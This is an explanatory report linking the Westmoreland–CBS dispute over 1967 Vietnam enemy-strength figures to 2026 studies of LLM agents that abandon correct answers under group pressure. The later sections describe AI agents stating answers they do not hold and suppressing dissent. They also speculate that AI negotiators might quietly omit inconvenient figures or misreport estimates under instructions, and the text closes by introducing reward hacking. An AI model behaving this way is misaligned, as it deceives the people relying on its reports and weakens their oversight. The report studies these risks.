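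McChristian also said that the new intelligence raised the figures by "almost two to one". That ratio fits only the irregulars, whose number MACV's new research had raised by a factor of about 1.8. The same research would have raised total enemy strength by only about half, but the MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour took him to mean that the whole enemy was twice as strong as the official count.

Hawkins admitted that he had told his staff to cut the numbers. Boies asked whether any intelligence justified those orders, and he replied, "There was none, sir," and said the orders were not proper. His subordinate, Colonel David Morgan, had said in a deposition that Hawkins ordered him to have analysts lower their figures for support units. Hawkins also called the figures "crap" on the stand. That made CBS's editing of the word less important to the truth of the charge, but it did not make the editing any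 more honest.

The link from Hawkins to Westmoreland was weaker. Hawkins testified that Westmoreland had called higher figures "politically unacceptable" and that he believed the orders came from Westmoreland. Burt's side maintained that Hawkins had acted without his commander's authority. An officer who hears his general call a number unacceptable may well start cutting without an order, and in that case both men could be telling the truth as they remember it.

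### Meacham's letters

Commander James Meacham, a naval officer, worked on MACV's order of battle and wrote to his wife almost every day. On 3 January 1985 Boies read from ten of these letters while questioning Crile. Farber (1985), in *CBS Jury Is Told of Officer's Letters Citing 'Lies' About Enemy Strength*, quotes what Meacham wrote on 21 March 1968 about a press briefing on enemy strength: "I have never in my life assembled such a pack of truly gargantuan falsehoods." In a later letter he said that Defense Intelligence Agency officials knew "we've been falsifying the figures" but could not work out which ones. The documentary had used a third letter, in which he described how his staff "started with the answer" and then found figures that would produce it.

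Meacham would not stand by the plain meaning of his words. In 1981 he told Crile and Adams that nobody he knew had faked intelligence and that the dispute was over interpretation. In an affidavit, he attributed the language to boredom. His former wife said in her own affidavit that she had kept the letters because they might be of historical importance.

The letters are better evidence than the retraction, because he wrote them at the time to his wife, whom he had no reason to deceive. Boredom may have led him to exaggerate, but it does not explain why he also told her that he had reported "the doctoring of the strength figures" to a superior. However, the passages that Boies read show how MACV's staff handled its figures in the spring of 1968, after Tet, so they are only indirect evidence about the estimate of November 1967.

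Meacham also appeared in the documentary and confirmed that superiors had asked him to tamper with figures on enemy strength stored in a computer after Tet. Cooley told the same story, and Graham denied it. In a part of his interview that CBS did not broadcast, Meacham said the episode was considerably more complicated.

### Settlement

Westmoreland dropped the suit with about a week of the trial left, and the two sides announced their agreement on 18 February 1985. CBS paid him nothing, did not apologise and remained free to show the programme again. In a joint statement, CBS said it had never meant to assert, and did not believe, that he "was unpatriotic or disloyal in performing his duties as he saw them". Westmoreland expressed respect for CBS's journalistic tradition and for journalists' right to present views contrary to his own.

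"I consider that I've won," Westmoreland told reporters, adding that the joint statement would have satisfied him at any point since the broadcast. Burt said it looked to him like an apology. Boies disagreed, pointing to the words "as he saw them". He argued that CBS had never doubted that Westmoreland thought he was serving his country, and had questioned only whether that entitled him to mislead it. CBS said in a separate statement that nothing in the trial had diminished its belief that the broadcast was "fair and accurate". When Robert MacNeil asked Burt how this fitted with a restored reputation for Westmoreland, Burt conceded that the two positions could not be reconciled.

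The timing suggests several reasons for the withdrawal. McChristian and Hawkins had just testified, and on 15 February, two days before the parties reached terms, Leval ruled that Westmoreland had to meet the standard of clear and convincing evidence. *CBS, Westmoreland Agree to Disagree* also cites a *Washington Post* report that many of his supporters thought he had run out of money. Burt denied that the testimony had forced the withdrawal, but even Reed Irvine, a press critic who had supported Westmoreland throughout, could see no reason for him to give up unless he expected to lose. CBS had reasons to settle too, since the case was expensive and the jury might have criticised its methods, as another jury had criticised *Time*'s.

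### What remained without a verdict

Westmoreland withdrew his suit before the jury ruled, so no court has decided whether he ordered a dishonest ceiling, whether the broadcast was false, or whether its makers believed it. Even a verdict would not have settled how large the enemy was, whether the militia belonged in the count, or whether Helms and Carver should have accepted the Saigon terms.

The evidence from the case was more useful than a verdict would have been. Hawkins's admission, supported by Morgan's account, established that MACV officers lowered some figures without intelligence to justify the change. The exhibits that Moïse catalogues, which include the 1967 cables of Komer, Abrams, Westmoreland, Carver and Bunker, supply much of what historians now know about the bargaining. Some of the sworn statements covered more than the disputed categories. Joseph Stumpf, a CIA analyst who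 went to Vietnam in December 1967 to check MACV's figures for Viet Cong recruitment, said he found that command pressure was forcing them down.

This came out only through a libel suit because earlier investigators had lacked either the means or the will to uncover it. The CIA's reviewers in 1968 examined only their own agency and kept the results secret, the Army declined to investigate, and the Pike committee had to fight for information. The estimate's paragraphs on enemy strength recorded no dissents, so outsiders could not learn from them who had disagreed or about what. In the lawsuit, each side needed the documents to win and could question the other's witnesses under oath. When the suit ended, seventeen years after the estimate, the lawyers' fees had reached an estimated seven to nine million dollars, and the CIA's 1968 report on Adams's complaint was still secret.

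## Whether AI agents give up correct answers to a group

In several experiments from 2026, language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, often dropped a correct answer after reading that others had given a wrong one. They did this even though they had no superiors to obey or careers to protect, unlike the officials who negotiated the 1967 estimate. It is harder to tell whether the others persuaded a model or only changed what it wrote.

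### How agents discuss a question

An AI agent, in these experiments, is a language model with a role and a series of messages to answer. A multi-agent discussion, which researchers also call a debate, usually runs as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Software copies the answers, sometimes with the reasoning behind them, into the messages that the other agents receive.
3. Each agent answers again and may keep or change its answer.
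4. After a fixed number of rounds, the software takes the majority answer as the group's.

The agents are often copies of one model. They can still start with different answers, because the way models generate text involves some randomness.

A model receives its peers' answers only as text, so experimenters can write those answers themselves and confront one agent with a group that is unanimously wrong. The psychologist Solomon Asch confronted people with such a group in 1951, asking them to compare the lengths of lines after his confederates had all named an obviously wrong line. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that Asch's subjects went along with the group in about 32 percent of the trials, but in only 5.5 percent when a single confederate gave the right answer.

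### How often a wrong majority wins

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, repeated this test on 23 models that anyone can download. Each model first answered alone. On the questions it got right, it then answered again after reading that four peers all agreed on the same wrong answer. On average, models switched to that answer on 22.8 percent of multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, 54.8 percent of difficult science questions, and 71.0 percent of short factual questions without answer options.

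Some of the correct answers that models gave up were lucky guesses, which they had little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked only at correct answers that a model had already kept when one peer contradicted it. When four peers contradicted it, the model still gave up 14.7 percent of these answers on general knowledge and 34.4 percent on science, so guessing explains only part of the effect.

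The models also varied widely around these averages. On general knowledge, the steadiest model gave way 1.8 percent of the time and the least steady 83.7 percent. More accurate models tended to yield less, but the number of parameters a model uses, a rough measure of its size, made no difference. The average on general knowledge fell from 22.8 to 18.6 percent when the peers expressed great certainty, and rose to 24.9 percent when they added a one-line reason.

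### Argument, pressure and chance

An agent may also change its answer just because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. They gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU-Pro to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. That made 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Starting from the same first answer, each agent then answered again in three separate runs:

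- In the first, it reconsidered the question without seeing any other agent's answer.
- In the second, it saw the other four agents' answers, with no reasons.
- In the third, it saw their answers and their reasoning.

The group cannot have caused a change in the first run. If an agent kept its answer in that run but adopted a peer's answer in the second, Hao and colleagues counted the change as conformity. If it changed its answer only in the third, they attributed the change to the reasoning. The table shows how these changes affected the agents' accuracy.

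| When the agent changed | Total | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| After seeing bare answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The largest group of changes, 37 percent of all pairs, had nothing to do with peers. Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable without peers, 960 (29.3 percent) changed when peers' bare answers were shown. Some of those changes were probably still due to chance, because a single control run cannot identify every unstable answer.

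The control matters even more for some other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed about 12 percent of its answers without any input from peers, but Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. An experimenter who only counted changes after a discussion would have called Qwen3-Plus extremely conformist, when it was mostly unstable.

Conformity also corrected some errors. Stable agents that had been right gave up 295 of 1,466 answers, about 20 percent. Stable agents that had been wrong adopted a correct answer in 349 of the 920 cases where a peer had one, about 38 percent. So bare answers moved GPT-4o towards the truth more readily than away from it when a peer had the correct answer. About half of the stable wrong agents had no such peer.

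Letting the agents read one another's reasoning did not improve on this. Among the agents that changed their answers only after reading an argument, slightly more gave up a correct answer than gained one. The difference is small, but it does not fit the assumption that persuasion is the healthy form of influence and conformity the unhealthy one. The arguments did not improve the majority vote either, which was right on 77.35 percent of all the questions both after the agents had reconsidered alone and after they had read one another's reasoning.

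Hao and colleagues also tested 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, varying how one peer presented the same wrong answer. When the peer gave only the answer, GPT-4o adopted it 64.4 percent of the time. Adding text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing raised this to 78.2 percent, and adding a plausible false argument raised it to 87.0 percent. The plausible argument also misled DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus most often, though the empty text made DeepSeek less likely to yield. For GPT-4o, at least, part of an argument's persuasive effect comes from its looking like an argument.

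### What remains inside an agent that yields

All of these measurements rely on what an agent writes. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tried to examine the model's internal processing as well, using questions that take two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The agent first answered correctly, and then three scripted peers all gave a wrong capital, such as Rome. Nobody wrote the word "Spain", so any sign of it inside the model had to come from the model's own processing.

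A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates such a list into a ranking of the words the model is inclined to produce. Ni and Zou applied it just before the agent wrote its second answer. They recorded the share of readings in which "Spain", or its equivalent in other questions, ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 entries, and subtracted the share for an unrelated country or city. A score of 0.85 means that the unspoken word's share was 85 percentage points higher than the unrelated word's.

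They also repeated the test after replacing the agent's earlier answer in the transcript with only a note that the agent had submitted one.

| Model | Yielded, earlier answer visible | Yielded, earlier answer hidden | Score when yielding, answer visible | Score when yielding, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
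| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Agents that wrote the group's answer still carried a trace of the premise behind their own answer, clearly in three models and barely in Llama. The trace appeared in all four models when the agents' earlier answer was hidden. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the agents were only reading "Madrid" in the transcript and associating it with Spain.

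Qwen3.5-4B yielded on 8 percent of the questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 percent when that answer was hidden. It had looked like the most independent of the four models in the first version, but most of that apparent independence came from seeing its own words in the transcript, which is a model's only record of what it said. Llama moved in the opposite direction, from 90 to 71 percent, so seeing an earlier answer does not affect every model the same way. The percentage for how often a model conforms is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the transcript.

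Ni and Zou caution that the trace does not show belief, because the model can work out "Spain" from the question again each time. A person who has agreed to say "Rome" may likewise still think of Barcelona when someone mentions the church. To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, they artificially strengthened the signal for it in agents that had yielded. In Qwen3.5-4B this restored the original answer in up to 41 percent of cases, against 8 percent when they strengthened an unrelated word. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19 and 9 percent, and in Gemma and Llama strengthening the premise had no effect. The evidence for something like a suppressed answer is therefore strongest in one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which yielded only about 55 times in the main experiment.

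The absence of a trace is even harder to interpret. In another test, a coordinator told the agents which answer to report regardless of what they believed, and they complied almost every time. The score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three models, although nobody had given the agents a reason to change their minds.

That last test most closely matches the case of Colonel Graham, who by Allen's account later admitted that he had not believed the 300,000 figure he defended in 1967. Even if Allen remembered this correctly, Ni and Zou cannot show that any model likewise said something it did not believe. Graham was also upholding the position of his own headquarters, whereas the scripted peers had no authority over the agent. If an AI agent defends a figure because of its instructions, the lens may show no sign of the answer it would have given otherwise. Its supervisors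 could then know less than Allen, who eventually heard the truth from Graham himself.

### Own groups, other groups and a single ally

Human conformity depends heavily on who makes up the majority. Soffer and colleagues tested whether the same is true of AI models, using nine sets of questions and 12 downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, then showed it wrong answers from seven scripted peers. When the peers had no group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time.

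The experimenters then added a sentence telling the model which group it belonged to and labeled each peer. Conformity rose to 16.7 percent when the majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when it came from another group. Even with arbitrary labels, a model in "Group Blue" followed a Blue majority 16.4 percent of the time and a Green one 4.2 percent. When the labels identified peers as AI systems or humans, models followed an AI majority 17.4 percent of the time and a human majority 11.8 percent. The rate for human majorities was not reliably different from the rate without labels.

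These effects are modest by human standards. In a comparable 1990 experiment with people, conformity rose from 32 percent to 58 percent with the subject's own group and fell to 8 percent with another group. Most of the effect in models also comes from conforming less to outsiders, rather than more to insiders. This helps when the outsiders are wrong, as they always were here, but it would hurt accuracy if they were right.

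Experiments conflict on whether a single ally helps AI agents resist a group that is wrong. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one correct voice in an otherwise wrong group cut conformity from 22.8 to 15.3 percent on general knowledge, from 54.8 to 46.0 percent on science, and from 71.0 to 54.9 percent on short factual questions. The largest proportional reduction was about a third, whereas Asch's human subjects conformed less than a fifth as often once they had an ally. Soffer and colleagues found no benefit on average. Conformity went from 13.3 to 14.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

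Differences between the models may explain much of the conflict between the two studies' results. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, all four models with at least 27 billion parameters yielded slightly less when they had an ally, while five of the eight smaller models yielded more. Hussain and Nielbo tested no models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. The groups also differed in size, and a single voice is harder to overlook in a group of four than in a group of seven.

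The smaller models seemed to choose an answer by how many peers gave it. They kept following the wrong answer when they had one or two allies for the right one, and abandoned it only as those allies approached a majority. GPT-4o behaved similarly when Hao and colleagues set the answers of its four peers. It was right 14.0 percent of the time when one peer was right, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. If an agent chooses this way, a dissenter with good evidence has hardly more influence than one with none.

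Group labels could even make a correct ally counterproductive. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to another, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. The effect was larger when the majority and the model were labelled "safety-aligned" and the ally was not. Most of these effects shrank or disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which also cut conformity in the unlabelled test from 13.3 to 6.7 percent.

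### What in a message changes an answer

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied live discussions, in which all the agents can influence one another at once. It mainly traced what in a peer's message swayed the agent reading it, rather than which agent swayed which. Each discussion was among three copies of one model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, and the question set had 2,400 questions. For comparison, the same agents also answered the questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's messages.

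To find out when agents changed their answers, they first took cases in which an agent had done so and made it answer immediately after reading its peers' responses, before it could write any reasoning. In Qwen, 65.4 percent of the changes had already happened by then, against 22.3 percent when agents changed their answers without peers. The figures were 52.4 and 35.4 percent for Llama, and 48.5 and 12.6 percent for Gemma. In many cases, then, the agent changed its answer before it wrote the reasoning that appears above the new answer in the transcript, and a reader could easily mistake that reasoning for the cause of the change.

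Batra and colleagues separated the answers in peers' messages from the arguments and found that, in Qwen, the argument alone shifted the receiving agent's preference about twice as much as the answer alone. This is compatible with the GPT-4o results, in which more agents switched after seeing only answers than held out until they saw reasons. An answer is enough to move an agent that is already close to switching, and an argument moves some of the others.

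All three models also gave a peer's text considerably more weight when the experimenters presented the same text as the agent's own earlier opinion. A description of the peer's past accuracy mattered more than its status. In all three models, a peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

On questions with a known answer, three rounds of discussion improved on a simple vote by 1.2 percentage points in Qwen and Gemma, and by an uncertain 0.5 points in Llama. More worryingly, the groups were unanimous and wrong more often than agents that had worked alone, by 3.1 points in Qwen, 3.6 in Gemma and 7.4 in Llama. When a group began split two to one and ended in agreement, it settled on the majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases, whether or not that answer was right.

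Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same questions, three agents are worth

*n* = 3 ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*)

independent ones. With no correlation *n* is 3, and with perfect correlation it is 1. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided the agents, three agents in discussion were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, and three that had worked separately were worth between 1.70 and 2.10. A low number is not bad in itself, since agents that have all learned the right answer from one colleague will be right together. But it means that the second and third signatures on an agreed answer add almost no evidence that it is true.

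### When agents keep dissent to themselves

A group can correct a wrong majority only if the members who know better say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, worked out how much silence a group can bear. Their mathematical model has three rates:

- *c*, the withholding rate, is the chance that an agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
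- *a* is the chance that an agent which has done this also adopts the answer privately.
- *γ* is the net rate at which agents that state their own view, and see others dissent from it, move to the correct answer.

Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and only a small minority is right. In each round, the share of agents that are right is multiplied by roughly

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The correct minority grows if this is more than 1, which happens when *c* is below *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*). One of their simulations used *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55. With those values, the minority grows by about 27 percent a round if agents withhold 30 percent of their disagreements, and shrinks by about 17 percent if they withhold 70 percent. If *a* is zero, silent agents never change their minds and the threshold is 1, so the minority can still grow as long as agents voice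 some of their disagreements. Silence does lasting damage in this model because some of the silent agents eventually come to agree with the majority.

Mansuri and colleagues then tested the prediction on teams of real models. In the main task, five agents on a hiring panel had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate by three findings to one, and each agent also had private notes. For most agents, the briefing and notes together gave four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, so careful counting led to the wrong choice. The other agents had notes that were enough on their own to point to the better candidate, and the panel's pooled notes always pointed to that candidate too. In each round, each agent stated a choice and could share one note, and in a separate query it gave an answer that no other agent would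 see.

Across nine models, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding exceeded the threshold. To test whether withholding was the cause, the experimenters controlled the public answers of four of the models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When they published the private answers instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o mini, an older model. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private.

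That last result changes what withholding means in newer models. Mansuri and colleagues counted an agent as withholding whenever it stated the majority's view against its previous private answer, even if its private answer had also changed in the same round. In models that reason before answering, the private answer usually had changed, and the evidence shared so far usually favoured the majority too. Most of these agents had stopped disagreeing rather than hidden their disagreement, sometimes because other agents had not yet shared the notes that would have supported their dissent.

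Reasoning made this worse. Turning reasoning off or down increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the experimenters could do so, and models that reasoned also tended to share the notes that supported their own choice. This seems to contradict Soffer and colleagues, who found that reasoning halved conformity, but one agent in their test had everything it needed to find the answer, while most agents on the hiring panel did not. An agent that reasons well from a misleading selection of evidence becomes harder to correct.

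The threshold is less reliable outside this task. The same pattern appeared in two of three other problem sets, but not clearly in the third, where agents had to combine facts from several documents. Teams also recovered from a wrong start more often than the model predicted, because the model tracks the agents' opinions but not the evidence they present.

### Newer models and questions without an answer key

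None of these six studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Mansuri and colleagues came closest, using recent but lighter commercial models such as gpt-5.6-luna and gemini-3.8-flash. Most of the others used modest-sized downloadable models, partly because researchers can examine their internal workings.

More capable models will probably give way less often on problems they can solve. Hussain and Nielbo found that models conformed much less in subjects where they were more accurate. But on short factual questions, which a model can answer only from memory and cannot check, the more accurate models gave way almost as often as the others. Models gave way most often when the answer was a number, 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent when it was a person's name. The size of a hidden army is also a number, and nobody can derive it from first principles.

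Unanimous scripted peers also make yielding look more common than it would be in an ordinary discussion, because copies of a model that knows a fact seldom all get it wrong. When Ni and Zou had three copies of a model debate 200 facts that it knew, only 29 Llama agents switched from the right answer to a peer's wrong one in the first round, and no more than six agents did so with any other model.

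All but one of the studies scored agents against known answers. An intelligence estimate has no answer key, and neither did 700 of the questions that Batra and colleagues used, on subjects such as term limits for legislators or whether schools should group pupils by ability. Compared with working alone, discussion raised the rate of unanimity in groups of Qwen3.5-9B agents by 34 percentage points on the public-policy questions and 37 points on moral dilemmas. Discussion made almost no difference where the answer was obvious from the start, as with plainly harmful requests.

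Nobody can say whether these groups agreed on better or worse answers. Another AI model wrote the questions, each with two options. But both sides of each question were defensible, and someone who saw only the final answers would have learned much less about the disagreement than someone who saw the agents' first answers.

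## AI drafters that carry their agency's instructions

The scripted peers in those experiments had no authority over the agent they misled. In Saigon, by Carver's account, MACV's headquarters had fixed its negotiators' total in advance, so no majority had talked them into it. If agencies used AI agents to draft a joint text, each agent would likewise have to follow the instructions of one organisation, its principal, and the principals might want different things.

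### What the agencies use AI for

There is no public evidence that any agency uses AI to negotiate a national estimate. Officials describe a more modest use, helping the analyst who writes the draft. In a speech in April 2026, the CIA's Deputy Director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

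Key judgments are the conclusions at the front of an assessment, so helping with them is more than clerical work. In the 1967 estimate, the low figures were in the conclusions, but the warning about them was on page 20.

Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) opens by calling this the first intelligence report written without human involvement, but later says only that it "may be" the first. It adds that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. None of this amounts to coordination, since an agency does not have to bargain over its own report.

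Agencies also face pressure to speed up the later stages. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, an opinion article, points out that an analyst can now get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate the result. The article recommends redesigning the process and does not propose that software do the negotiating, but a manager who sees coordination as the bottleneck has an obvious reason to try that.

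The risks of current uses are already visible. Lillis and Cohen (2026), citing their sources in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report, in which AI had played a part, said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that sharing them may spread an illusion of understanding.

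Officially, people remain in charge. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), CIA Director Ratcliffe promised to "take smart risks" with AI but said "only people can decide which path to follow". Meanwhile, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees all the agencies, was drafting a framework to speed up adoption.

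ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already set rules for the agencies. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject what the AI produces. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else.

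### How the agencies coordinate an estimate now

Helms ran the CIA and also issued the estimate. A December 2004 law separated the two jobs. Under the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section, a council of senior analysts and outside experts produces national estimates. The Director of National Intelligence, who does not run the CIA, can dismiss the council's members at any time. The CIA can therefore disagree with the Director's text without contradicting its own chief, which Adams's superiors could not easily have done.

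The stages of producing an estimate have changed little since Sherman Kent's time. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes them as running from terms of reference through a draft and coordination to the agency heads. According to ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* (2008), the council's chairman and vice chairman review and approve everything it issues. The council's senior officers can also send policymakers personal assessments without coordinating them with other agencies. Adams had no such outlet, though as a junior analyst he would not have qualified for this one.

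The law now also requires estimates to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) adds that significant differences between agencies should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", and that analysts must not shape an assessment to suit a policy. An analyst who thinks somebody has broken these standards can go to an ombudsman in the Director's office, normally after trying their own agency's procedures.

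Agencies still use their right to dissent. A 2025 assessment concluded that Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. The FBI agreed, but its analysts judged that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate to the United States. The memorandum includes this partial dissent and was public by May, according to Axios' *U.S. intel agencies don't believe Maduro regime directs Venezuelan gang* (2025).

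The same assessment shows how weak the protection can be. The timeline in CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* records that in March 2025 the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the subject and produce a new assessment that reflected "basic common sense". In April, apparently in another email, he asked the council to rewrite the document "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the President. A senior official may reasonably ask analysts to reconsider a question, but how an opponent might use the answer is not evidence about Venezuela, just as Komer's worry about the press was not evidence about the Viet Cong. The text that became public kept the finding that the regime did not direct the gang.

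Coordination has since run into more basic trouble. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, during a feud with Gabbard's office, and recently resumed co-authoring some of them. A CIA spokesperson responded that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. In a fuller version of the same Reuters story, the Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, three anonymous current and former officials said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not name the topics. The council has moved into ODNI's headquarters, and in *Estimating the estimators* the historian Tom Griffin cites a report that several of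 its senior staff left in June 2026.

The formal rules are better than those of 1967, but the people who apply them are under strain. The procedure doesn't stop an agency from sending a representative with fixed instructions, and it wouldn't stop the agency from giving the same instructions to an AI agent that helps him redraft.

### The texts each side will sign

The following argument is based on the 1967 figures, not on an experiment. If all parties to a negotiation must agree, the final text has to be one that every party would sign. If no such text exists, the talks deadlock, and they can end in agreement only if at least one party becomes willing to sign something it would have refused before.

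Suppose MACV would sign any text whose total did not exceed a ceiling *T* of 300,000. Suppose also that the CIA had a minimum figure, *f*, for each category the text printed. For a text that prints *n* categories, there is an overlap only if

*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ ≤ *T*.

Removing a category takes its minimum off the left side and leaves the ceiling unchanged. An omission therefore always makes agreement easier, however strong the evidence for the omitted category. The other party must still be willing to sign a text that leaves the category out, and Carver became willing on 13 September.

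The low ends of the August draft add up to 431,000, which is 131,000 over the ceiling. Leaving the line for irregulars blank lowers the total to 311,000, still 11,000 too many. Bargaining over the remaining four lines took off another 12,000, so it took both changes to get under the ceiling and reach the agreed low end of 299,000.

The calculation also suggests why the irregulars, rather than another group, had to be left out. The table starts from the low figures that the delegates accepted in Saigon, adds the August draft's 120,000 irregulars, and then leaves out one category at a time.

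| Category left out | Low end of the total | Compared with 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 419,000 | 119,000 over |
| Administrative services | 384,000 | 84,000 over |
| Guerrillas | 349,000 | 49,000 over |
| Political cadre | 344,000 | 44,000 over |
| Regulars | 300,000 | exactly at the ceiling |
| Irregulars | 299,000 | 1,000 under |

Only two omissions would have brought the total low enough, and one was the enemy's regular army, which nobody could have left out of a published estimate of enemy strength. MACV may have kept the political cadre in its total, although they were not soldiers, because dropping them would still have left it far too high.

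The fit is less exact than it looks in the table. The agreed range ran up to 334,000, so either the ceiling applied only to the low end or MACV relaxed it. The CIA's minimums are also inferred from what Carver accepted. He might have accepted lower figures, though it is unlikely that he would have gone 119,000 lower.

An AI agent could find such an omission much faster than Carver did. Including or omitting each of five categories gives only 32 combinations, and a program could check them all at once. It could also look for wording vague enough for both sides to accept. The agent could hide the militia without being ordered to, if it was told to reach agreement within certain limits and found that leaving out a line satisfied them. Helms put Carver in a similar position by asking for an agreement without naming a number.

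Adding agencies does not help, because each new signatory can only rule out texts that the others would accept. A long list of agencies on the cover may therefore mean that the text is vaguer, not that more people found the evidence convincing.

This logic does not apply to a dissent footnote, because a footnote does not need the other side's consent. MACV would have disliked a footnote listing 120,000 irregulars almost as much as a line in the table, since a reporter could have quoted either. But an agency with a seat on the Intelligence Board could have entered one anyway.

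### Pooling evidence instead

Two agencies that wanted the best estimate, and did not have to satisfy anyone's ceiling, would combine what they knew. In the simplest version, each supplies a figure, and the combined estimate is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*,

where *a* and *b* are the two figures and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the first one's evidence deserves. Neither side has a veto. A party with poor evidence gets a low weight, even if it feels strongly about the answer.

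Bargaining left the estimate with no figure for the irregulars, while pooling would have produced one. The CIA's August draft put them at 120,000, and a MACV draft study dated September gave the same number for the militia, so any weighting of the two gives 120,000. The categories may not have matched exactly, because the CIA's irregulars could also have included the Assault Youth. Still, pooling would have made this one of the firmer figures in the estimate, since two staffs had arrived at it.

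The service troops are a harder case. MACV put them at 29,000, and the midpoint of the CIA's August range was 50,000. Weighting the two figures equally gives 39,500, and giving the CIA's figure twice the weight gives 43,000. The agreed range was 35,000 to 40,000. Someone who saw only that range could not have told whether the delegates had weighed the evidence or split the difference.

The two methods respond differently to new evidence. If a captured document had convinced everyone in Saigon that there were 20,000 more guerrillas than they had thought, pooling would have raised the total by 20,000. Under a ceiling of 300,000, the low end could rise by only 1,000, so the delegates would have had to cut some other category by 19,000, although they had learned nothing about it.

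Removing the veto only partly solves the problem, because a party that knows the formula can adjust its figure to get the result it wants. If MACV had wanted a result of 35,000 service troops, and had known that the CIA would report 50,000 and that the two figures would be averaged, it could have reported 20,000. Pooling works only when the parties report what they believe, which an agent under instructions may not do.

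Most of the experiments on group discussion resemble pooling more than the 1967 negotiations in Saigon, because no agent could block a result. They show how a group can lose a correct answer by accident, but provide little evidence about how it might bargain one away.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

An AI agent can follow instructions that nobody wrote into its prompt. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it may instead learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

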